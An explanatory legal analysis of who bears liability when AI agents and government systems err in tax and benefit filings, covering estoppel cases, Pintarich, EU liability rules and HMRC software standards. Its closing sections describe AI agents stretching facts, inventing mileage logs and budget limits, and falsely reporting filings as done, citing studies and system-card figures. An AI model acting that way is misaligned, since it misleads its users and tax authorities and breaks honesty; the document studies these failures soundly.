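Public bodies' systems can also make mistakes. HMRC's system could accept a return it should reject, an official chatbot could mislead the café owner's agent, or a tax authority's software could send a letter that promises more than the authority meant. She could often hold a company to statements like these or claim compensation, as Jake Moffatt did from Air Canada, but doing either against a government is much harder.

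### Errors in the filing system

Suppose the agent claims both the flat mileage allowance and the actual running costs of the same van. British tax rules don't allow both, but HMRC's system misses the conflict and returns a success code. The café owner still owes the correct tax, because the code means only that the return has arrived. After receiving the return, HMRC has nine months to correct obvious errors and usually a year to open an enquiry.

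She is better placed if the mistake came from HMRC's own calculator, which her software has to use. She would still owe any tax the calculator missed, but HMRC could hardly call her careless for using it.

HMRC's system might instead reject a valid return on the last evening. The return would not count as delivered, but HMRC accepts that problems with its online services can be a reasonable excuse for lateness. An error code in the 500s would be good evidence of such a problem, because it points to HMRC's server. In variant B the code was in the 400s, which points to her software.

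### Wrong advice from the American government

The rule of estoppel stops someone from going back on a statement after another person has relied on it. American courts apply it readily to companies but hardly ever to the federal government.

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Crop Ins. Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho told the local committee of a government insurer that they were sowing 460 acres of spring wheat, 400 of them on land already sown with winter wheat. The committee told them the whole crop was insurable. Drought destroyed most of it, and the insurer refused to pay for the 400 acres because its regulations excluded them.

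The court assumed that a private insurer would have had to pay, but ruled for the government by five votes to four. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official has exceeded his authority, even if the official doesn't know the limits of that authority. The regulations had appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, so they bound the farmers whether or not the farmers had read them.

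Justice Robert Jackson thought this absurd. He wrote that a farmer who read the whole Register "would never get time to plant any crops". The majority had repeated an old saying that people must turn square corners when they deal with the government, and Jackson saw no reason why the corners should be "a one-way street". His point about reading time is weaker for someone whose AI agent can read the whole Register, and courts may come to expect that person to know more.

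The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with poor eyesight, had a disability pension and drove a school bus part-time. In 1986 he asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn without losing the pension. A specialist told him the old rule, which Congress had changed four years earlier, and gave him an outdated official form that confirmed it. He worked overtime, earned $19,936 and lost six months of pension, worth $3,993.

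The Constitution lets money leave the Treasury only as Congress has authorised, and Congress had not authorised this payment. The court reasoned that if an official's mistake could create a right to money, officials could give away what Congress had refused. It also feared endless lawsuits, and thought agencies would respond by giving less advice, which would hurt people who can't afford a lawyer or accountant. Richmond couldn't have sued for damages either, because the statute that lets people sue the federal government for its employees' wrongs excludes claims of misrepresentation.

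The ruling covers claims for public money, and the court left open whether estoppel could ever work against the government in other kinds of cases. Congress can also provide relief by law. In 1989 it passed a law that treats people as having applied earlier for Social Security if they failed to apply because the agency misinformed them. But the law refers to misinformation from "any officer or employee" of the agency, so a claimant whose agent had consulted an official chatbot would have to argue that these words cover software. The same difficulty affects a tax rule that makes the IRS cancel penalties caused by its own wrong written advice.

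### What auditors found in the IRS chatbot

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) audits the IRS. TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026) examined a chatbot for people who owe tax or haven't filed. The chatbot gives prewritten answers and doesn't use generative AI.

In March 2025 the auditors followed 206 routes through the chatbot's menus and found answers that needed improvement on 29 of them. Some links were broken, and one answer offered a form without explaining how to complete it. The auditors also typed 53 terms into the search box. For 44 of them, the chatbot either did not recognise the term or gave an inadequate answer. "Debit Card" brought back the opening menu, and some terms produced programming code.

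The IRS had not assessed how accurate or effective the chatbot was. The chatbot ended each session by asking users whether the information had helped and thanking them for feedback that would improve the service, but IRS officials told the auditors that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The IRS agreed with all nine of TIGTA's recommendations and says it has fixed the broken links and inadequate answers. In the IRS's own surveys, 80% of taxpayers considered its chatbots unhelpful, according to MeriTalk.

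Most of the answers the audit cites are incomplete rather than false. A person who gets a useless answer can telephone instead, but an AI agent may fill the gap with a guess that ends up in the user's return. After Richmond, the IRS faces little legal risk from a bad chatbot, so the pressure to improve it has to come mainly from auditors and Congress.

### Legitimate expectations in Britain

British courts give somewhat more protection. If HMRC leads someone to believe that she is acting correctly when she isn't, she may have what HMRC and the courts call a legitimate expectation that it will treat her as it said it would. HMRC's *Incorrect Advice to Customers*, part of a manual for its staff, accepts that wrong advice binds HMRC only if the customer passes all of these tests:

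- She made it plain that she wanted fully considered advice, and what she would use it for.
- She supplied all the relevant information.
- The advice was clear and unqualified.
- She acted on it.
- She would suffer real harm if HMRC now applied the correct law.
- Applying the correct law would be so unfair that it would be an abuse of power.

Even then, the protection covers only the past. HMRC must tell her the correct treatment, which normally applies from the date it points out the error.

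The last test is hard to pass. In a case brought by the company Aozora, the Court of Appeal accepted that a taxpayer could rely on a clear statement in an HMRC manual. But HMRC could still depart from it, according to Ross Martin's *No legitimate expectation that HMRC manuals were correct*. The manual gave only HMRC's opinion of the law, and the company had specialist advisers.

A user of the government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, would struggle to get that far. Tax Adviser's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* reports that government testing suggested about 90% of the chatbot's answers were accurate, but that the charity LITRG found it less reliable in a smaller test of tax questions. The article also warns that people may rely on an answer's opening statement and ignore the conditions that follow.

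An AI agent could do the same. Suppose the café owner's agent asks the chatbot whether she can claim mileage for driving from home to her café. The chatbot first confirms that she can claim for business journeys, then explains that ordinary commuting doesn't count. The agent acts only on the first sentence and claims 2,000 miles at 45p, which cuts her bill by £234. She has no legitimate expectation, because the full answer was right. If the agent is her tool, she received the commuting rule when the agent did, even if she never saw it.

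She would probably lose even if the chatbot had simply been wrong. According to Which?, the chatbot isn't allowed to act as a professional tax adviser, and each answer encourages the user to check the information. HMRC could therefore argue that she hadn't asked for considered advice and that the answer came with a qualification. She might do better on the test of reliance. In Aozora's case, the Court of Appeal held that a claim needn't fail just because an adviser, rather than the taxpayer, had relied on the guidance. A court could accept that she had relied on the chatbot through her agent.

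The disclaimers seem fair as long as the chatbot is a free extra. They would be harder to defend if the government cut its telephone helplines and left people with nobody better to ask. ICAEW's *Government's AI chatbot now available for tax queries* includes the chatbot's effect on helplines among its concerns.

### Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation

The Federal Court of Australia case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) concerned a letter that the tax office's software composed and nobody there read. Joseph Pintarich had filed four years of returns late and owed about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest.

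Ian Celantano, the official who handled the request, discussed it with Pintarich by telephone. Pintarich remembered hearing that if he paid by February "it will all be over and done with". Celantano wrote in his note that Pintarich should pay the tax while the office considered the interest. Pintarich asked for the terms in writing so that he could show them to his bank.

Celantano typed some details into a template for bulk letters. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, said, "We agree to accept a lump sum payment of $839,115.43", and described this sum as a payout figure that included interest. Celantano didn't read the letter before it went out and later couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got there. The bank lent Pintarich the money because of the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office then decided that he still owed nearly all the interest. It eventually cancelled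 part of that interest, but pointed out that later account statements had shown he still owed interest.

Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power to cancel the interest and couldn't reverse that decision. All three appeal judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter supported him. Two of them still ruled against him because, in their view, a decision to cancel interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, and had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such a situation unlikely to arise often.

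Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He would have asked whether the official's conduct fell within the agency's normal practice and whether outsiders would have understood it as a decision. In his view, if Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, it would still have been the office's decision. Kerr found it artificial to treat the letter as binding on the payment date but not on the interest. He also noted that computers already made many government decisions without any human thought, and doubted that cases like this would stay rare.

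Kerr's view is more convincing because the majority's test depends on facts that only the tax office can know, and it protects the office most when its staff are least attentive. The result might also have been different if Pintarich had raised arguments based on contract and estoppel earlier. The judges themselves suggested these arguments at the appeal hearing, but then ruled that it was too late to raise them because the tax office might have called other evidence.

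In October 2018, the High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). Senators questioned the tax commissioners about the case (Lian, *A bad look*). *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* (Legalwise Seminars) warns that the tax office could use the same argument about other automated letters.

A taxpayer could also use this argument against a tax authority, by saying that a penalty notice no official considered is not a decision because it involved no mental process. Legislatures can prevent this by giving computer decisions legal force. In Britain, the Finance Act 2020 lets HMRC use a computer to do what the tax laws allow an officer to do. HMRC would therefore find it awkward to enforce penalties its computer issued while denying that it is bound by concessions the computer made.

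### Should the same rule apply to both sides?

The café owner can't disown a return by proving that she never read it, yet in Pintarich the tax office disowned a letter partly because its official had never read it. There are good reasons to treat them somewhat differently. Other taxpayers pay for a government's mistakes, and two people with the same income should owe the same tax, even if one of them got a bad answer from a chatbot. If the government were bound by its mistakes, a dishonest official could also help a friend by making one deliberately, and a single faulty template could give away millions before anyone noticed.

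The case for holding the public body responsible is that it chose its software and can test it, while the citizen can't inspect the software or take her tax affairs elsewhere. An authority that is never held liable for its errors also has less reason to look for them. *Government agencies must be held responsible for negative outcomes* (Sill, 2026) argues for enforceable accountability when agencies use AI, including AI they buy from a vendor.

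Most of the reasons for protecting the government apply to promises it had no legal power to make. Nobody could lawfully have paid Richmond his pension for those six months. But Celantano had the power to cancel all of Pintarich's interest, so holding the tax office to its letter would not have overridden Parliament. In Richmond's case, Justice Byron White made a similar distinction between asking a court to restrain an agency's discretion and asking it to make the agency break a statute.

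A fairer rule would bind an authority to what its system told someone if the person reasonably relied on it and the authority could lawfully have agreed to it. If the authority had no power to agree, it could still cancel penalties caused by its own error.

### An IRS agent that prepares fraud cases

The IRS uses machine-learning models to flag unusual returns, which it then compares with other data for signs of fraud or identity theft. It is now piloting its own AI agent to work on the cases that follow. Jim Clifford, the IRS official in charge of this area, wants the agent to review and summarise the taxpayer's reply, "build a case" and pass it to an employee to decide (Bracken, 2026, *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*). Clifford said that people would always make the judgments, and gave no date for deployment.

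The pilot leaves the decision with a human, as Pintarich would require. But an employee can only weigh the evidence they see. Contestability's *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”* (2026) describes a hypothetical taxpayer who moves house and sends the IRS a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer. The tool's summary mentions only that the taxpayer provided address documents. The employee reads the summary and keeps the refund on hold. The taxpayer can't tell whether anyone saw the employer's letter.

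Clifford's account, as reported, doesn't make clear whether employees will see the original pages, whether the IRS will keep the summaries or whether it will tell taxpayers about the tool. The IRS also has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them, according to *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026).

### When the two agents deal with each other

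If that taxpayer also used an agent, her agent might have left the employer's letter out of the reply, or the IRS's agent might have left it out of the summary. Nobody can tell which without records from both sides.

The user should assume she will have to prove her side of the exchange. LITRG calls it crucial to keep a clear record of any official guidance she relies on. For GOV.UK Chat this means taking screenshots, according to Ross Martin's *Official government AI chatbot to answer tax queries*. An agent could keep this record automatically, provided it saves the full exchange and every document it sent, not just its own summary.

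The public body should keep the original documents, the agent's summary, the version of the software and a record of what the employee opened. HMRC tells its staff to record how they decide whether wrong advice binds HMRC, but that doesn't require them to keep every chatbot conversation. An agency's logs may also be wrong. TIGTA found IRS reports that showed one employee handling 603 live chats at once, although the system allowed only three.

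A taxpayer's options for contesting the result differ by country. In the United States, if the IRS proposes extra tax, she can go to the Tax Court before paying. The court generally looks at the evidence afresh, so a document that the IRS's agent overlooked can still count. If the IRS is only holding back a refund, she may have to wait six months to sue.

In Britain, the café owner can ask a different HMRC officer to review a tax decision, or appeal to the tax tribunal. But the tribunal generally can't enforce a legitimate expectation. She must apply to the High Court for that, promptly and within three months at most. A court case might be worthwhile for a debt like Pintarich's, but not for £234. She could instead complain for free to HMRC and then to the independent Adjudicator, who can recommend compensation. She can also use data protection law to request the information HMRC holds about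 her, which could include an agent's summary. HMRC can withhold material if releasing it would harm tax collection.

Whichever route she takes, she should handle the objection herself rather than leave it to her agent. If her agent sends the same incomplete file and the authority's agent summarises it again, the official will see the same case as before. She should check the file, send the missing document and ask for a named official to confirm that they have read it.

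## Can the user recover from the company that built the agent?

The user normally has to pay the public body first, whatever her agent did wrong. She can then try to recover the money from the company that built the agent, much as Wayne Lee reached a settlement with the accountant who never filed his returns.

The café owner must first work out what the mistake cost her, which is often less than it seems. In variant A, she can't claim the £260 of extra tax, because she would have owed it anyway. Her loss is the penalty of up to £78, some interest and the cost of putting things right. In variant D, if she has to supply the lunches at 64p each and they cost her £4 each to make, she loses £10,080 over the year. She can't claim the £19,200 she meant to charge, because at that price she would have lost the contract.

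The loss can be larger when an agent fails to claim something the user was entitled to. If an agent reports that it has claimed Universal Credit when it hasn't, the user may lose several months of payments, because officials can backdate a claim by a month at most, and only for limited reasons.

Penalties can be hard to pass on even when the maker was at fault. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the Court of Appeal stopped a supermarket from suing its directors and employees to recover a competition fine, because the law treated the wrongdoing as the company's own. HMRC penalises an inaccurate return only if the taxpayer was at least careless, so a maker could argue that the café owner is paying for her own carelessness. She could answer that an ordinary slip is much less serious than breaking competition law.

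### What the contract promises

The contract is usually the user's best route because it can cover purely financial losses, but the maker wrote its terms. Makers of tax software generally disclaim liability for accuracy, and Frankfurt Kurnit expects sellers of AI agents to limit damages and make customers responsible for complying with the law. The limit can be very low. OpenAI's general terms of December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the customer's payments for the service over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater.

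Frankfurt Kurnit also expect sellers to make human oversight a condition of the contract. If the café owner agreed to check every document before the agent sent it, the maker could argue that she broke the contract. That argument would be less convincing if the maker had advertised the agent as able to file tax returns unsupervised.

Some sellers offer a guarantee as well as a disclaimer. Intuit has for years promised American TurboTax customers that it will pay any penalty and interest caused by a calculation error in the software. That promise would help little in variant A, where the agent misread the takings but the tax calculation was correct. A British guarantee limited to calculations would cover even less, because HMRC's calculator works out the tax. A useful guarantee for an AI agent would also have to cover misread records, invented facts and false reports that a return has been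 filed.

English law can override a disclaimer. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business that uses its own standard terms can rely on a clause limiting its liability only if the clause is reasonable. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), a council had bought software to help it run the community charge, a flat local tax on adults. The software overstated the number of people who would pay, so the council set the charge too low. The supplier's terms capped its liability at £100,000, but the council had lost far more and the supplier was insured for £50 million. The courts held that the cap was unreasonable.

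The café owner could use this case to argue that a small customer who can't negotiate the terms or inspect the software shouldn't bear a large loss. The maker would answer that it charges her a few pounds a month and can't insure every customer's business at that price. A court might accept a modest cap but reject one that leaves her with almost nothing.

Someone who uses an agent mainly for private purposes, such as claiming a benefit, has stronger rights. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must be of satisfactory quality and fit for its purpose, and the seller can't exclude this by contract. The café owner probably isn't a consumer, because she uses the agent mainly for her business.

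### Negligence and purely financial loss

A user could also sue the maker for negligence, for example for not testing whether the agent copies decimal points correctly. Frankfurt Kurnit says a court might examine, among other things, whether a company tested its agent, monitored its outputs and kept people involved. The firm also expects standards to rise quickly, so supervision that seems reasonable now could later look careless.

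Negligence law mainly protects people and property. If a faulty controller sets fire to the café's kitchen, the owner can claim for the damage and for the income she loses during repairs. But if an agent's mistake only costs her money, lawyers call this pure economic loss, and English courts usually reject the claim. They do so partly because a single careless act can cost a huge number of people money, and partly because people can use contracts to decide who bears such losses. Many American states have a similar "economic loss rule", which stops a buyer from using negligence to get around the limits in a sales contract.

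The main English exception is for someone who takes responsibility for a task or for advice, knowing that another person will rely on it. It comes from *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), in which an advertising agency lost money after a bank gave a favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The House of Lords accepted that a careless statement could create liability for financial loss, but the agency lost its case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

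An accountant who prepares a client's return clearly takes on this kind of responsibility, whereas a company that sells a blank spreadsheet doesn't. An AI agent that chooses which reliefs to claim is closer to the accountant, especially if its maker advertises it as a replacement for one. But the maker's disclaimer may have the same effect as the bank's if it passes the test of reasonableness.

The maker may also be able to show that it took care. Dodwell and colleagues found that software developers often struggle to get clear answers from HMRC about complicated tax rules and have to rely on their own judgment. A maker that chose a sensible reading of an unclear rule wasn't necessarily negligent, even if HMRC later disagreed. This defence wouldn't cover an invented mileage log, and in California the maker also couldn't argue that its AI had acted autonomously.

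### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability law lets an injured person claim from a manufacturer without proving negligence. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) extends EU product liability law to AI agents by counting software as a product, including software that people use online without installing it. According to the European Parliament's summary, the directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, which did not clearly cover software. It may be hard to apply this date to an agent that its maker updates every few weeks.

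The directive would remove several of the obstacles that users face in other claims:

- The maker can't exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract.
- If the injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence.
- If it is too difficult to prove a defect because the technology is complex, the court can presume one, provided that the injured person shows that a defect is likely.
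- If a defective AI model made the agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either the maker or the model developer.

But the directive covers only death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes; and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. According to its preamble, pure economic loss should not by itself trigger liability.

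The directive therefore doesn't cover a tax penalty or a benefit that someone fails to receive. Suppose a man in Dublin asks an agent to apply for a benefit worth €200 a month. The agent reports that it has applied, but it hasn't, and he loses €600 before he finds out. He can't recover that money from the maker under the directive. It is also doubtful whether the agent counts as defective, because the test is whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and an unsent form is not an obvious safety problem.

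He might do better if the agent had deleted his only copies of the letters he needed for the claim. The directive covers loss of personal data and compensates "all material losses" that result from it. He could argue that these include the €600 as well as the cost of replacing the letters. The café owner couldn't use this argument for her sales records, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, even if she also uses it privately. A tax authority couldn't claim for its own losses either, because only natural persons can claim.

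*Agents IA* (2026), from the French AI news site ActuIA, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan Chase's 13 October warning that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the resulting losses. A European user in that position might get nothing from the bank and have no claim under the directive, although she could still sue the agent's maker under her contract or national law.

The directive doesn't apply to the café owner in England. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987, which is based on the older European rules, doesn't clearly treat software as a product, and it doesn't compensate pure economic loss either.

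### Would the AI Liability Directive have helped?

The European Commission proposed a second law, the *AI Liability Directive* (2022), to fill some of these gaps. It would have applied to claims against anyone whose fault led an AI system to cause harm. The Commission meant it to cover "any type of damage and any type of victim", including companies.

The proposal would have made fault-based claims easier to prove. If the café owner's lawyer showed that the maker negligently skipped its tests on prices, but couldn't show that this caused the agent to write £0.64, a court could have presumed the causal link if it was reasonably likely. The maker would then have had to disprove it. For AI systems that EU law doesn't class as high-risk, the court would first have had to find that the link was excessively difficult to prove. Language models fit that condition well because their mistakes are hard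 to trace.

The proposal also covered AI agents better than chatbots, because it excluded cases where an AI system only gave advice and a person then decided what to do. If the café owner had read a suggested price and typed it into the form herself, she would have had to rely on ordinary law.

Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. This would probably not have helped her, because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes software that authorities use to decide who gets benefits, but not software that citizens use to claim them.

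More importantly, the proposal left each country to decide which kinds of loss a person could recover. French law is fairly open to negligence claims for purely financial loss, while German law usually rejects them. A French user would therefore have gained more than a German one.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The withdrawal became official that October (European Parliament, *AI liability directive*). Parliament's consumer protection committee had called the proposal premature and unnecessary.

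The argument has since resumed, with Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asking for new liability rules in a debate in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in its AI Act.

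Neither argument quite applies to a failed tax return. Product liability law already covers exploding chargers, and the new directive extends it to software that injures people. The AI Act sets requirements meant to prevent harm, but the Commission pointed out in its 2022 proposal that such requirements don't compensate anyone. A new law would help users of tax and benefit agents only if it also covered financial loss.

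### Can a software company be a tax preparer or its customer's agent?

In the United States, the agent's maker may have its own duties to the tax authority. Federal law defines a tax return preparer as someone who is paid to prepare all or a substantial part of a return, or who employs others to do it. The definition excludes people who provide only mechanical help, such as typing.

In 1985 the IRS ruled that a company running a computerised service for tax practitioners was a preparer, because its program made substantive decisions about tax. An AI agent that decides what is taxable and which deductions to claim also goes well beyond mechanical help. It is less clear whether the ruling extends to software that taxpayers run themselves. For the purpose of protecting the confidentiality of tax information, federal rules expressly treat developers of tax software as preparers.

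A tax preparer that takes an unreasonable position on a return can owe a penalty of $1,000 or half of what it earned from the return, whichever is greater. For wilful or reckless conduct, the penalty is $5,000 or three-quarters of those earnings, whichever is greater. The money goes to the government, not the taxpayer. But the risk of a penalty gives the company that built the agent a reason to check the agent's work, and a finding that the company was a preparer might help the taxpayer argue that it owed her a professional's duty of care.

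*Mobley v. Workday* raises a similar question about whether a software company is doing a job for its customers or only selling them a tool. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software and got none of them. He sued Workday, alleging that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. Workday answered that it was not his employer or a prospective one.

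American discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. In 2024 a federal judge in California let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead on the theory that employers had handed part of their hiring to the company. Mobley alleged that Workday's software took part in choosing candidates and did more than apply the employers' criteria. The judge did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the ruling suggests that a seller of AI can be directly liable, along with the customer that uses the AI.

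The ruling would be more useful to people harmed by the café owner's AI agent than to the café owner herself. She is in the position of the employers, and the judge wasn't asked what Workday owed them. But if a court accepted that the maker was her legal agent, the maker would owe her the same duties as a human bookkeeper and might have to compensate her for breaking them. The maker's terms would probably deny this relationship, so she would have to show that the maker had nevertheless agreed to act for her. That is hard if it only sold her a subscription.

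### What HMRC expects of software makers

About 90% of returns across all taxes in 2024–25 reached HMRC through other companies' software, according to an HMRC policy paper on software standards (HMRC, 2026). But Dodwell and colleagues found that most individuals who filed their own income tax returns online for 2023–24 used HMRC's website, and only 153,060, or 3.3%, used commercial software. Making Tax Digital will sharply raise the number using commercial software.

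HMRC's guidelines on generative AI, published on 28 January 2026, have no penalty of their own, unlike its binding Terms of use. HMRC asks developers to show users which source data the AI used, monitor the software continuously, flag complicated tax questions and prompt users to check results where needed. It also says the software should "clearly remind users that it is their responsibility" to file accurate returns.

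Neither document gives a taxpayer a right to compensation. She could use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful maker does. If her agent never asked her to check anything, that would support a claim that its maker was negligent. The guidelines also give some protection to a maker that follows them, because every reminder that the user is responsible for accuracy makes it harder for her to argue that she relied on the software.

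HMRC's plan for stronger standards, published on 26 March 2026, adds no enforceable requirements yet. HMRC want future standards to require developers to show that their calculations are accurate, keep clear records of what users and software did, report serious faults promptly and design their products to prevent large-scale abuse. HMRC plan to test draft standards with developers until early 2027 and revise them in mid to late 2027. Better records would help a user show whether she or the agent entered a figure.

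The plan covers only software that connects to HMRC through an API. It would not cover a general-purpose agent that prepares figures for the user to type into HMRC's website, or one that fills in the web pages itself in breach of HMRC's rules. The new standards could therefore miss the agents that are least visible to HMRC.

### Should developers have to guarantee accuracy?

Dodwell and colleagues considered this question in a July 2025 paper for the Tax Law Review Committee, a group of tax specialists at Britain's Institute for Fiscal Studies. They found little appetite for making developers responsible for accuracy. Accountants and professional bodies told them that errors were uncommon and that commercial pressure dealt with them well enough.

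This evidence is weaker for someone like the café owner. The paper's interviews didn't include individual customers, who are less able than accountants to spot an error or put pressure on a supplier. The paper is also mainly about software in which a person enters the figures and approves the return. Commercial pressure is less effective if customers can't tell that their agent has made a mistake.

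The paper's 18 recommendations concentrate on preventing errors. HMRC currently recognises a product once its developer has run a set of test cases and sent in the results. It does not examine the software in detail. The paper recommends that HMRC set common standards and monitor whether developers meet them, instead of accepting their assurances. It recommends a register of software companies and a way for HMRC, the developer and the taxpayer to discuss a failed filing together. It also recommends extra checks in products for individuals and very small companies, for example to catch purchases entered twice.

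Another recommendation is for HMRC to explain when a taxpayer has taken reasonable care even though her software made an error. HMRC already accepts in its guidance that a software failure can excuse a late return, but Tax Adviser's *Digital filing* (2025) points out that the guidance has no equivalent for an incorrect return. Clear guidance might help most users more than a right to sue, because it could spare them the penalty.

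The paper advises against regulating developers as tax advisers, but the accountants' body ICAEW wanted software companies included when the government consulted on regulating tax advisers in 2024. Australia already counts them as providers of tax services. The case for including them is stronger when an AI agent decides how to treat an item of income, since that is much of what an adviser does.

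One of the possible standards the paper lists would require developers to make sure that the taxpayer has fully approved the return. If HMRC put this in its binding terms, an agent that completed the declaration by itself could lose its access to the API. The café owner would then have a chance to catch the missing £1,000 and the invented mileage before the return reached HMRC. But if she approved the return without reading it, the developer would have a much better defence against her claim.

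## Which kinds of agent misbehaviour do these rules miss?

Asking the café owner to approve her return protects her only if the agent shows her an honest one. Most of the errors described so far were simple breakdowns, such as a misread figure or a misplaced decimal point. But the invented mileage log is what researchers call an alignment failure, in which an agent pursues something other than what its user or maker intended, such as a finished claim instead of a true one.

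Whether a legal rule catches such conduct depends on what triggers the rule. The rules covered so far have four main triggers:

- A person's state of mind. The False Claims Act, British fraud law and the higher British tax penalties for deliberate errors all need someone who knew a statement was false or, under some of them, consciously took the risk.
- Notice to the other side. A bidder can escape a mistaken price if the council knew, or in some countries should have known, that it was wrong.
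- A foreseeable risk that someone failed to guard against. Negligence claims, British penalties for careless returns and the fines on Knight Capital and Citigroup work this way.
- A visible irregularity. Officials may have to query a strangely low bid, and the Tax Court thought Dealers Auto Auction should have noticed an implausible number of forms.

Some duties apply without any trigger. The café owner owes the right tax whatever anybody knew, and the government can recover Universal Credit that she wasn't entitled to. The gaps in the rules therefore mostly affect penalties, compensation and the chance that anyone finds the error.

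Much of the evidence on misbehaviour comes from system cards, in which AI companies report their own tests of a new model. Most of the figures below come from coding and office work. They help show which failures happen and whether newer models do better, but they aren't error rates for tax returns.

### Stretching the facts to claim more

Suppose the café owner claims her van's actual running costs, £5,000 for the year, instead of mileage. About 60% of her driving is for the café, but she has kept no record of it. She has told the agent to claim every relief, so it puts the business share at 90%. This literally follows her instruction, but it adds £1,500 of expenses that she isn't entitled to and cuts her bill by £390.

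Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, found that AI agents misstated facts without being told to. They had two agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. The buyer's agent had instructions to keep the cost down, stay flexible and obtain the source code, while the seller's had to raise revenue and protect its intellectual property. Neither had a negotiating script. The agents reached a deal every time, and in the process invented budget limits and cost pressures that were not in their instructions.

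The paper describes these inventions as consistent but doesn't count them, and a coding agent designed and ran the experiments with little human steering. According to Nair, a May 2026 New York University study had a similar result in commercial simulations. Neither study shows how often agents do this in real use. Human negotiators bluff about budgets too, but a bluff that is normal in a negotiation may be an offence in a tax return, and an agent may not distinguish between the two.

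HMRC gets no warning of the stretched claim, because 90% is a believable figure for a caterer's van and the return may show only total expenses. For the same reason, the café owner could read the return carefully and still miss it.

British tax law still works reasonably well. She owes the £390, and HMRC could call it careless to give such an open-ended instruction without recording her driving, for which the maximum penalty would be £117. The False Claims Act would be harder to apply if she had claimed the same van costs on an American federal grant. Since the SuperValu decision, courts look at what the defendant actually believed, and she had no belief about the 90%.

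*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes between a person using an agent purely as a tool, a person planning with an agent, and an agent drifting by itself. If the café owner and her agent had discussed the van and settled on 90% together, she would know how weak the figure was, and the ordinary rules on knowledge would apply. Those rules are harder to apply when the agent chooses 90% alone.

Gervais and Nay would treat an agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes, and attribute it to the people responsible for the agent. They point out that courts can't read minds anyway. Judges infer intention from what people do, and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. The paper proposes five factors for deciding when to do the same with an AI agent:

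- how far it chose its own methods
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain what it did
- how risky the setting is, and how vulnerable the people using it are

Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that these factors are not yet a recognised legal test. The factors are also better at identifying risky products than dishonest acts. An agent that files tax returns by itself would score highly on most of them whether it had deliberately overstated the van's business use or misread a receipt.

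The proposal could also be harsh on the user. If HMRC could attribute the agent's intention to the café owner, her error would be treated as deliberate and her maximum penalty would rise from £117 to £273, even though her own conduct was no worse. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility among developers, suppliers and users according to what each controlled, and accept that conduct might count as intentional in a claim for compensation but not in a prosecution. On that basis, the intention should count mainly against the maker, which decided how the agent handles missing information.

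### Inventing the evidence

In variant C the agent needed mileage records that didn't exist. Anthropic tested its models in similar situations for the April 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those results, describes prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled blanks. The model made up the missing material 6.2% of the time.

Other prompts called for a tool the model didn't have. Mythos Preview passed 84.8% of these tests, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26.0%. Earlier models often made up results as though they had run a database search. Anthropic designed these tests to provoke fabrication, so models probably fabricate less often in ordinary work.

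If the invented mileage goes into the café owner's return, HMRC sees only a deduction. If an officer later asks for evidence, the agent can send a false log that looks neater than the patchy records many honest traders keep. The owner would recognise the log as false if she does all the driving herself, but if she employs a driver, 4,000 miles might look right to her too.

HMRC has longer to assess the unpaid tax if a person invents the log than if an AI agent does. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, it normally has four years from the end of the tax year, six if the loss was caused carelessly and 20 if it was caused deliberately. The longer limits also apply when someone acting for the taxpayer caused the loss. If a human bookkeeper had invented the log, HMRC could assess the tax until April 2047. With an AI agent, the deadline is April 2033 if the café owner was careless and April 2031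 if she wasn't.

HMRC could also penalise the bookkeeper directly, because the Finance Act 2007 covers a person who deliberately supplies false information for somebody else's return. That rule doesn't cover an AI agent, which isn't a person, or the agent's maker, who didn't deliberately supply the log.

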